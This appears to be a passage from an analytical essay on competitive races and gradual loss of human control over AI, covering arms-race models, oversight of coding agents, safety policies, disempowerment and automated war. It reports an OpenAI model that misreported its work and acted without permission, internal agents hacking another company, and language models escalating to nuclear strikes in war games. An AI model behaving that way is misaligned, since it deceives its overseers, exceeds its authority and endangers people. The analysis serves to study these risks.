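The worry that rivals wear down each other's precautions is older than Critch's post. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models it as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

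A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

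*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half of the time.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
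|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities, because a team takes more risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. However, extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, since only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is then unlikely to win. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real researchers were close to having no knowledge of capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their benchmark scores, which brings them closer to knowing each other's capabilities.

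The model assumes that the teams differ only by a random draw. This makes the danger independent of which team wins, so the model can't be evidence for that independence. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions always slow a team down and that the race has a single finish, so no customer can abandon a team whose early products misbehave. Real industries vary more than this. Critch himself notes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that there are historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

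### Users who stop approving each step

The check closest to Critch's board meetings, though on a much smaller scale, is a programmer's approval of an AI agent's next action. Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally required this approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users do this more often as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's study, adds that some of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to be replacing advance approval with watching and stepping in.

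In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its plans, so software rather than the user decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons. Users were approving 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The share of dangerous commands the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

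People evidently do hand over control, but rivalry may have little to do with it. Clicking "approve" all day is tedious, and a programmer working alone will tire of it too. The payoffs also differ from those in the game. If the human check catches one dangerous command in seven and its replacement catches most of them, two companies that both drop the human check are better off than before, so they face no dilemma. Users also kept some checks, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

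Competition could still matter at the next step. Anthropic found that business customers who used the automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes. If the mode causes that difference, those customers' competitors have a reason to adopt it, but the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than treat it as an inevitable result of the agent's ability. Anthropic's change of default is an example, because one company's decision changed the checks for many users at once. Another company in its position might have kept the prompts and tried to make people read them.

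### A safety pledge that depended on rivals

Developers' own promises are better evidence of competitive pressure. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. In February 2026 it removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

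This reasoning is almost the same as that of Critch's board. Anthropic added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it changed its policy in response to what it expected its rivals to do.

The change was smaller than it may sound, though. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. A footnote to the old promise also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

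This difference in starting point could decide the outcome of the two-board game. Two boards following the old rule would keep their checks, because neither would see the other drop them, but two following the new rule could each wait indefinitely for the other.

The change also had causes other than rivalry. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new policy that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also cites a RAND report that judged the highest standard of security against theft to be currently impossible, so no company could have met that standard, even without competitors. Still, a company with no competitors could have kept its promise by pausing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can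 slow down without help from regulators.

Companies have also copied each other's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have now followed Anthropic, and they worry that some will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If companies copy safeguards as readily as shortcuts, whether safeguards get stronger or weaker may depend on which company moves first. That would make the process less agent-agnostic than Critch's stories suggest.

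### Two developers that held back

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls this a rare step for a major developer. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers, a group of customers it competes for with Anthropic. Competitive pressure evidently did not make OpenAI, one of the leading companies, release a model that had failed a safety test.

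OpenAI's decision not to release the model is a counterexample to the claim that any company in its position would have released it, but it is weaker evidence about harms that fall on other people. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI was still dealing with an incident in which hundreds of its internal agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. If OpenAI expected a bad release to drive away customers or provoke regulators, it had a selfish reason to wait, and the payoff for dropping the check was never 4. It was also working on more capable models, so it could give up one product and still compete.

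Hacking ability is a harder test, because most of the victims would be outsiders. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Moonshot therefore accepted a lower score even though developers compete by advertising their scores.

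Moonshot gave up little, however. The model kept its general coding skills, which matter to far more customers, and it still beat its predecessor on the hacking test. Moonshot may also have expected a penalty otherwise, since a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware. The case shows that competing companies can exercise restraint when they lose little by it, but we don't know what Moonshot would do if safety reduced its model's coding ability by 10%.

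According to The Indian Express, Moonshot did not want a model that anyone can download to advance the state of the art in hacking. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports Moonshot's assurance that the new model is less able to find security flaws than other advanced models. Because this limit depends on what other models can already do, it will allow Moonshot to release more dangerous models as its rivals' models get better at hacking. A company could faithfully follow such a rule, always staying behind the leader, and still be part of a race to the bottom.

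The same month that OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the idea. Both boards in the two-board game would also endorse a slowdown, since they prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2, but endorsing it would not change what either did next. But Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also said they would moderate their own pace, and a board with those payoffs would not do that without a binding agreement. Critch thought antitrust law might be one reason companies fail to make such agreements.

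## Loss of human leverage over firms and states

Workers, customers or a government can press a company to restore human checks it has dropped, but they have leverage only if the company would lose something by ignoring them. Suppose the dispatchers at a freight company strike to keep a say over the routes. If they still plan most of the routes, the trucks stop and the company has to negotiate. Once software plans nine routes in ten, the company can wait out the strike and then replace the remaining dispatchers.

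Replacing people weakens their leverage, which makes them less able to prevent further replacement. Competition gives companies a reason to automate, and this loss of leverage would explain why people could not later stop or reverse the automation.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this idea to whole societies. One of the six authors is David Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch. They ask what happens if AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump in ability and no plot by AI systems to seize power. Their argument consists of six claims:

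- Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees this.
- People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
- If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
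- Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since wealth, for example, buys political influence.
- If the systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose control of resources and events, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without trying matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. In their example, someone can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living. She can pay them mainly because others pay for her work. If she and everyone like her lost their wages, the farmers, shippers and baristas would have little reason to serve them.

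The American economy relies on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The two shares can move separately because households also spend profits, pensions and benefits. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. If workers spend 90% of their wages and owners spend 40% of their profits, consumer spending is 54 + 16 = 70. If automation then cuts wages to 30 and raises profits to 70, and spending habits stay the same, consumer spending falls to 27 + 28 = 55.

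Workers' spending has halved, but total spending has fallen by only about a fifth. Companies in this economy still depend on human customers, though richer ones. They would stop needing human customers altogether, as in the Production Web, only if their owners reinvested nearly everything or lost control of the companies.

Kulveit and colleagues allow for two stages of disempowerment. In what they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

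The loop could start before AI can do the work. If companies expect software to take over dispatching, they will train fewer dispatchers, and fewer people will choose the job. The resulting shortage gives companies another reason to buy the software.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes something similar inside government, where each decision that bypasses people weakens an institution's capacity for judgment. This is a loss of skill more than of leverage, because a government might keep the legal power to take decisions back from software but have nobody left who could make them well.

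### Economy, state and culture

A natural objection is that a state which still answers to its voters could protect people from changes in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system can influence the others for better or worse:

| From | To | Means of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | State | Lobbying, campaign donations |
| Economy | Culture | Advertising, ownership of media |
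| State | Economy | Regulation, taxes, property law |
| State | Culture | School curricula, limits on expression |
| Culture | State | Public opinion, protest |
| Culture | Economy | What people buy, which careers they respect |

The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. But governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, so they could still influence the industry in turn, though they acted late.

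A remedy in one system can also weaken people's position in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone who has lost a job. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs tax revenue from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people must now rely on the state to keep serving them.

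Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. If AI systems could develop and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive even if it killed the people who held it.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Reinforcing feedback does not always run away. Suppose people's present leverage is 100 points and some new automation costs them one point. If every point lost in one round causes *g* further points of loss in the next, the total loss is

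1 + *g* + *g*<sup>2</sup> + *g*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *g*), for *g* below 1.

If *g* is 0.5, the losses are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and they add up to 2 points. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses never shrink and continue until people have no leverage left. When *g* is 1.1, that takes 26 rounds.

A correcting response, such as protest or regulation, reduces the loss in each round. If it prevents *c* points of loss for every point lost in the previous round, the net strength of the loop falls from *g* to *g* − *c*. With a loop strength of 1.1, losses would keep growing without a correcting response. A correcting response of 0.3 lowers the net strength to 0.8, and the total loss levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points.

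The response also has to come in time. If it begins only after ten rounds, people have already lost about 16 points. They lose another 9 before the process stops, so the total is about 25 points instead of 5.

A response that relies on leverage may also weaken as people lose leverage. If its strength drops from 0.3 to 0.05 once people have lost 4 points, perhaps because strikes stop working, the net strength rises to 1.05 and the loss no longer stops at 5. If the first loss had been only half a point, the total would have been 2.5, too little to weaken the response. So a society could absorb many small shocks and still fail to recover from a larger one.

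Links between systems can have the same effect. Suppose each point of economic leverage lost causes half a point of further economic loss, and political leverage works the same way. With no link, a one-point loss in either grows to 2 points and stops. If each point lost in one also causes a loss of 0.3 points in the other, a one-point economic loss grows to about 3.1 points of economic leverage and 1.9 of political leverage. If the link is 0.6, each point lost in either system causes 1.1 more points of loss in total, so the loss keeps growing, even though it would have stopped in either system alone. The claim that the systems depend on each other is therefore one of the most important of the six, and one of the hardest to check, because leverage has no agreed unit.

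### States that live on oil

The closest thing to a historical test is a state that earns most of its money from oil. Economists and political scientists use the term "rentier state" for one that receives large payments from abroad and has little need to tax its people. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy observed that such a government is freer to buy off pressure groups and coerce its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live on the profits of AI to be similarly independent.

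Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, plots 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or, if they became independent later, in their first year of independence. The more oil income they had per person, the less of the following period they spent as democracies. No country with a high income from oil and gas successfully transitioned to democracy. Ross also cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy.

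This evidence mostly shows that oil helps autocracies last. Oil's effect on existing democracies is unclear, and that case is closer to what people in the United States or Europe would face. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find harm under certain conditions, such as in poorer countries. There are few oil-rich democracies to study; one is Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and still is.

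Who collects the money also matters. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found that the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or reversed once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and kept profits that had been going to foreign companies. In a study of five former Soviet states, oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. By analogy, AI might make a government independent of its citizens only if the government can collect the profits. If AI companies keep them, the government may come to depend on those companies.

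Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical, arguing that the political harm from oil is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They attribute the pattern there to survivorship bias, which comes from looking only at the cases that lasted. Elsewhere, oil may even have helped new democracies take root. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, democratised. These two cases do not contradict Ross's finding about high-income producers, since he measures oil income per person. Smith and Waldner think that a regime's institutions and the coalition behind it explain much of the difference between oil states. If so, the effect of a state no longer depending on taxpayers varies with who is in charge.

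Losing leverage is also different from becoming poor. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have little say over their governments, but those governments have spent a good deal of oil money on public services and jobs. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, is wrong to list the two countries with Venezuela as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. People who lost their leverage to AI might also live well for as long as their government chose to provide for them.

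*Position* urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for people's living costs, but its revenue would come from AI, so it would not make the government more dependent on the people it supported.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

One explanation for the pattern in oil states is that people demand more from a government that taxes them. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested this in a large Congolese city, where the provincial government collected property tax in a randomly chosen subset of 356 neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a 31% increase. Taking part cost the average person a day's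 household income.

An experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 people in Indonesia had a similar result. According to Ross, participants monitored public officials more closely when the experiment emphasised taxes, but not when it emphasised windfall income.

Other researchers have found that people demand as much accountability for oil and aid revenue as for taxes. In *Taxation without representation?* (2017), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues asked people in Ghana and Uganda to sign petitions and donate money to scrutinise how the government spent its revenue. About half did so, whether the revenue came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests that value-added taxes hide how much people pay, and that people feel they own all of the country's revenue, whatever its source.

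The experiment in *Accountability and taxation* distinguished between whether people had earned the taxed money and whether they had held it before the government took it. Taxation raised the demand for accountability when both were true. If governments gave everyone a share of AI profits and then taxed it back, people would have held the money but not earned it, so the tax might not make them demand as much accountability as a tax on wages would.

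These experiments all concern whether people make demands, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues also requires governments to become less willing to meet them. AI could reduce that willingness more than oil does. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and it can fall if they and the rest of the population desert it. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1979 but lost power in a revolution, which the sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed partly to his lack of an alliance with any independent social class. A government whose police and administration ran on software might not need such allies. The record of oil states may therefore understate the danger from AI, but it can't show by how much.

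### People who fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out most of what people would do. He finds that in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, all the feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He considers this implausible because new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

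Jedlička also thinks that people respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does. Voters who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management caused the layoffs. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, because people who expect to lose control may restrict AI first. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", after the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The social singularity could come first and change how AI develops, or prevent the technological one altogether.

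His charge is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They describe plenty of correcting feedback, including elections, strikes and the threat of revolt, and propose more, such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI. But they argue that AI would weaken this feedback. A government with good enough surveillance, for example, might predict a protest and stop it before it grew. They also expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get around it. They give no account of people using these responses successfully. In terms of the calculation, the dispute is about how large *c* is and whether it shrinks as people lose leverage.

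Jedlička's historical cases do not settle this. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A screenwriters' strike hurts studios because they need scripts, and it would hurt them much less if software could write scripts that audiences liked just as well. Such a strike provides correcting feedback, but it depends more directly than votes and laws do on the leverage people stand to lose.

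Anticipation is therefore the strongest part of his case. People who act on a forecast start responding at once instead of ten rounds later, while companies still need their labour and governments still need their taxes.

Mobilisation can also reinforce the process. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including employees and suppliers of AI companies, who defend the technology because their income depends on it. The bloc would grow with the industry. He also accepts that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might end up more secure. He thinks the future could unfold in several ways, some of which still end in disempowerment.

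### Driverless cars on California's freeways

California's response to two incidents involving driverless cars in November 2026 shows how quickly a government can act. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Waymo also restricted freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

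In every version of the Production Web, governments eventually fall behind the companies they are supposed to control. In this case, a state agency acted within a week, although nobody had been hurt, and the company complied. After similar incidents in May, however, California had imposed a restriction and Waymo had made changes, and neither prevented the incidents in November.

The ban addresses dangerous driving but not the replacement of drivers. Once Waymo's cars can handle construction zones, they can return to the freeways and take over more trips from human drivers. The ban may even help the cars spread by making them safer. A rule that protected human leverage might require a human driver in some vehicles, however well the software drove, or give drivers a vote on how a company introduced the software.

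The same distinction applies to the laws New York, California and Illinois have passed to regulate developers of the most capable AI systems. These laws can make AI less dangerous while leaving companies free to replace their staff with it. They also show that legislatures can still impose duties on powerful companies, and so could pass laws to protect human influence if voters wanted them.

### When companies can move

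Kulveit and colleagues share the worry behind version 1c of the Production Web, that countries with lax rules will outcompete those with strict ones. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where citizens have the least influence.

How soon this would happen depends on how much faster the lax countries grow. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the strict one grows by 2% a year. If the lax one grows by 5%, it will be twice as large as the strict one after about 24 years. If AI lifts its growth to 20%, this takes about four years. In the slower case, the strict country has several elections to adjust its rules or persuade other countries to adopt them.

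The Waymo ban went against this pattern, since the company also pulled back in other places. A company can't avoid the ban by moving, because it has to drive on California's freeways to carry passengers there. It can move a data centre or a headquarters much more easily. Competition between jurisdictions should therefore weaken rules about where companies operate more than rules about what they may sell to local customers.

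But a country can use access to its customers as a threat only while companies need those customers. If its people lost most of their income, or if companies came to sell mainly to one another, the threat would be weaker. The loop could therefore reduce the leverage that a large market provides, along with other forms of leverage. Countries that want to use their markets to set common rules have a reason to do so early.

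Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to keep regulating AI differently, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and worldwide as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Different rules would let some societies resist disempowerment and others learn from them, but they would also let companies move to places with looser rules.

### Does lost leverage cause further automation?

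Elster would want evidence for both halves of the loop. Oil states provide some evidence that governments respond less to people they don't need, at least in countries that were already autocratic. There is much less evidence for the other half, that people with less leverage face more automation as a result.

Human leverage slows automation only if people would use it to do so. Passengers who like driverless cars won't boycott them, and voters who enjoy cheap goods may not want to slow the companies that make them. In the Production Web, people get so much from the companies that for a long time few want to resist. Their loss of leverage would not explain why automation continued during those years, since they would have allowed it anyway. The loss would begin to matter when they changed their minds. This is the reverse of Pettit's standby loop, in that people do not ordinarily need their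 leverage, but it may no longer work when they try to use it.

A correlation between dispatchers' weaker bargaining power and further automation would not show that the brake had failed. Elster's objection to Cohen applies here, because one cause might produce both. Cheaper software weakens the dispatchers' bargaining position and also gives the company a reason to automate the rest of their work, so the two would go together even if bargaining power made no difference. Researchers would need to compare companies that could buy the same software at the same price but whose workers differed in their power to resist, perhaps because a change in labour law affected only some of them. If the companies whose workers had less power automated no faster, this half of the loop would be in doubt.

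Some employers might also automate to weaken a union. In that case the explanation is intentional, because it depends on what those employers want.

The loop also makes it harder to treat the agents as interchangeable. While a government needs its people's work and taxes, it has to provide for them to some extent, whoever is in office. Once it no longer needs them, it can choose whether to keep supporting them. Much the same is true of the owners of automated companies. When people lose their leverage, rulers lose a constraint that made them behave alike, so the outcome depends more on what the rulers want, unless competition between states removes the generous ones.

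## Deterrence and automated war

States compete by threatening one another as well as by attracting business. Critch considers wars and economies the two relatively obvious kinds of RAAP. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates war with a story called Flash War.

Countries A and B each develop AI that monitors the arsenals of foreign powers, hoping to deter the other from attacking. In version 1a, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies automatically if it detects an attack. A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, teams of people monitor the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. One team receives false information from its system, and again everyone dies.

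Software launches the attack in 1a and people launch it in 1b, but in both versions each side makes a major threat to deter the other's. Critch identifies this shared background as the RAAP.

Replacing the software with people shows less than it seems to, because their orders make them behave like the software, whereas a real officer might disobey. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Nobody knows whether they would have fired if he had passed on the warning, as another officer might well have done. If the claim covers only people who always obey, much of the outcome follows from how the agents are described.

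### An accident with a structural cause

Critch accepts that one could call these wars accidents and that more reliable detection would make them less likely, but he argues that deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause. He suggests that the policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe would call this a structural risk, meaning one that comes from the relationship between the agents. In this case, the two countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate.

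Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance of a false alarm every year, and any false alarm starts a war. Over 50 years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Better sensors that cut each system's annual chance to 0.1%, or operators who caught nine in ten false alarms, would reduce this to about 10%. If both countries gave up their threats of retaliation, the systems could keep malfunctioning at the original rate without starting a war. Removing either the malfunction or the threats would have prevented the war, so both pass the but-for test.

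Giving up the threats might make deliberate attacks more likely. If the threats prevent attacks that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each year, the countries would be about as likely to fight without them as before, though perhaps less destructively.

### The slow loop that builds the arsenals

Deterrence involves both correcting and reinforcing feedback, though Critch doesn't trace the feedback loop in Flash War. A country that drops its threat becomes easier to attack, which gives it a reason to restore the threat. This correcting feedback keeps the policy in place. Meanwhile, each country's weapons give the other more to fear, so the arsenals grow.

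The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described the growth of arsenals with two equations. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' military spending, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*.

The reaction rates *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint rates *α* and *β* measure how strongly the cost of each country's own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for each country's grievances and ambitions that don't depend on the other country's arms.

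Spending grows without limit when *kl* > *αβ*. If A permanently spends one unit more, B's spending eventually settles *l*/*β* units higher, and A's settles a further *k*/*α* higher for each of those units. Each round of responses multiplies the previous increase by *kl*/(*αβ*), so when this ratio is more than 1, each round adds more than the one before.

If both reaction rates are 0.3, both restraint rates are 0.4, and *g* and *h* are 10, then *kl* (0.09) is less than *αβ* (0.16), and the race settles with each country spending 100. If both reaction rates then rise to 0.5, perhaps because each country fears that the other's new weapons could destroy its own in a surprise attack, *kl* rises to 0.25, which is more than *αβ*, and spending grows without limit. Each country's spending doubles to 200 in about four years and reaches 1,000 in about 17.

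If only A becomes more reactive, *kl* is 0.15. The race still settles, but at 900 for A and 700 for B. One calm country can therefore prevent a runaway race, but the race can still be expensive. Whether the race runs away depends on how reactive the two countries are together, not on which one is calm, so the process is agent-agnostic in that respect.

Countries can also race to respond faster. If country A's weapons can reach country B in ten minutes, B can't spend fifteen deciding how to respond. B might hand part of the decision to software, and A then has to worry about a rival that can strike with less warning. Unlike spending, which can keep rising, response time can only fall so far, and people become too slow to take part in the decision well before countries reach that limit.

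Critch also imagines a slow world war, in which each side reluctantly builds ever more lethal robots to target the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. He thinks extinction may be less likely in a slow war than in a flash war, because people have more chances to make peace.

### The fast cascade that fires them

An arms race can take decades, but once two automated systems face each other, a war between them could start in minutes. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger cite in *ARCHES*, shows how quickly automated systems can react to one another.

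According to the US regulators who investigated, a mutual fund company had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm's target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, the traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Researchers still disagree about how much the seller contributed to the crash.

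Each program was following its owner's strategy, and the feedback came from the programs reacting to one another. The exchange could interrupt it because all the traders in those futures depended on the exchange. Two countries at war have no comparable authority over them, and nobody can reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

Flash War also involves far fewer steps. Country A's system falsely detects an attack and fires. Country B's system then correctly detects A's attack and fires back. B could have perfect sensors and still take part in the disaster, so improving one country's system prevents only that system's mistakes.

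### Well-meaning systems on a hair trigger

In the comments on the post, Shulman argued that Critch's scenarios are hard to bring about unless AI systems badly fail to serve their own users. Another commenter described a version of Flash War in which the systems mostly do serve their users. Each country's leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be extremely competent. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell the leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. When something triggers the commitments, either the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the systems are still better placed to conduct the war. Everyone believes at every step that they are doing what is best for their own side.

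Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. If AI were powerful enough for countries to let it launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining might still fail and end in mutual destruction, but the systems should have warned their leaders how likely this was.

The commenter replied that leaders might see a system outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume it would do so here. Competitive pressure could make them deploy it before checking, and countries have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might fear doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

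Shulman's objection works well against disasters that take everyone by surprise, but less well against risks that leaders understand and accept. In the false-alarm example, a well-calibrated system would forecast a 2% chance of war each year, but a government might still keep its weapons on alert if it thought disarming unilaterally was more dangerous. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers.

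A third commenter took the many nuclear near misses as an encouraging sign of strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. That may be right, but if one of them had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to discuss it, so the record makes the odds of avoiding war look better than they were.

### Language models in war games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose a move from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which didn't have to match the move. The game occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

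The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game escalated both moves to the maximum. This fits Critch's point about accidents, because the same malfunction would have done much less harm if GPT-5.2 had chosen a diplomatic protest.

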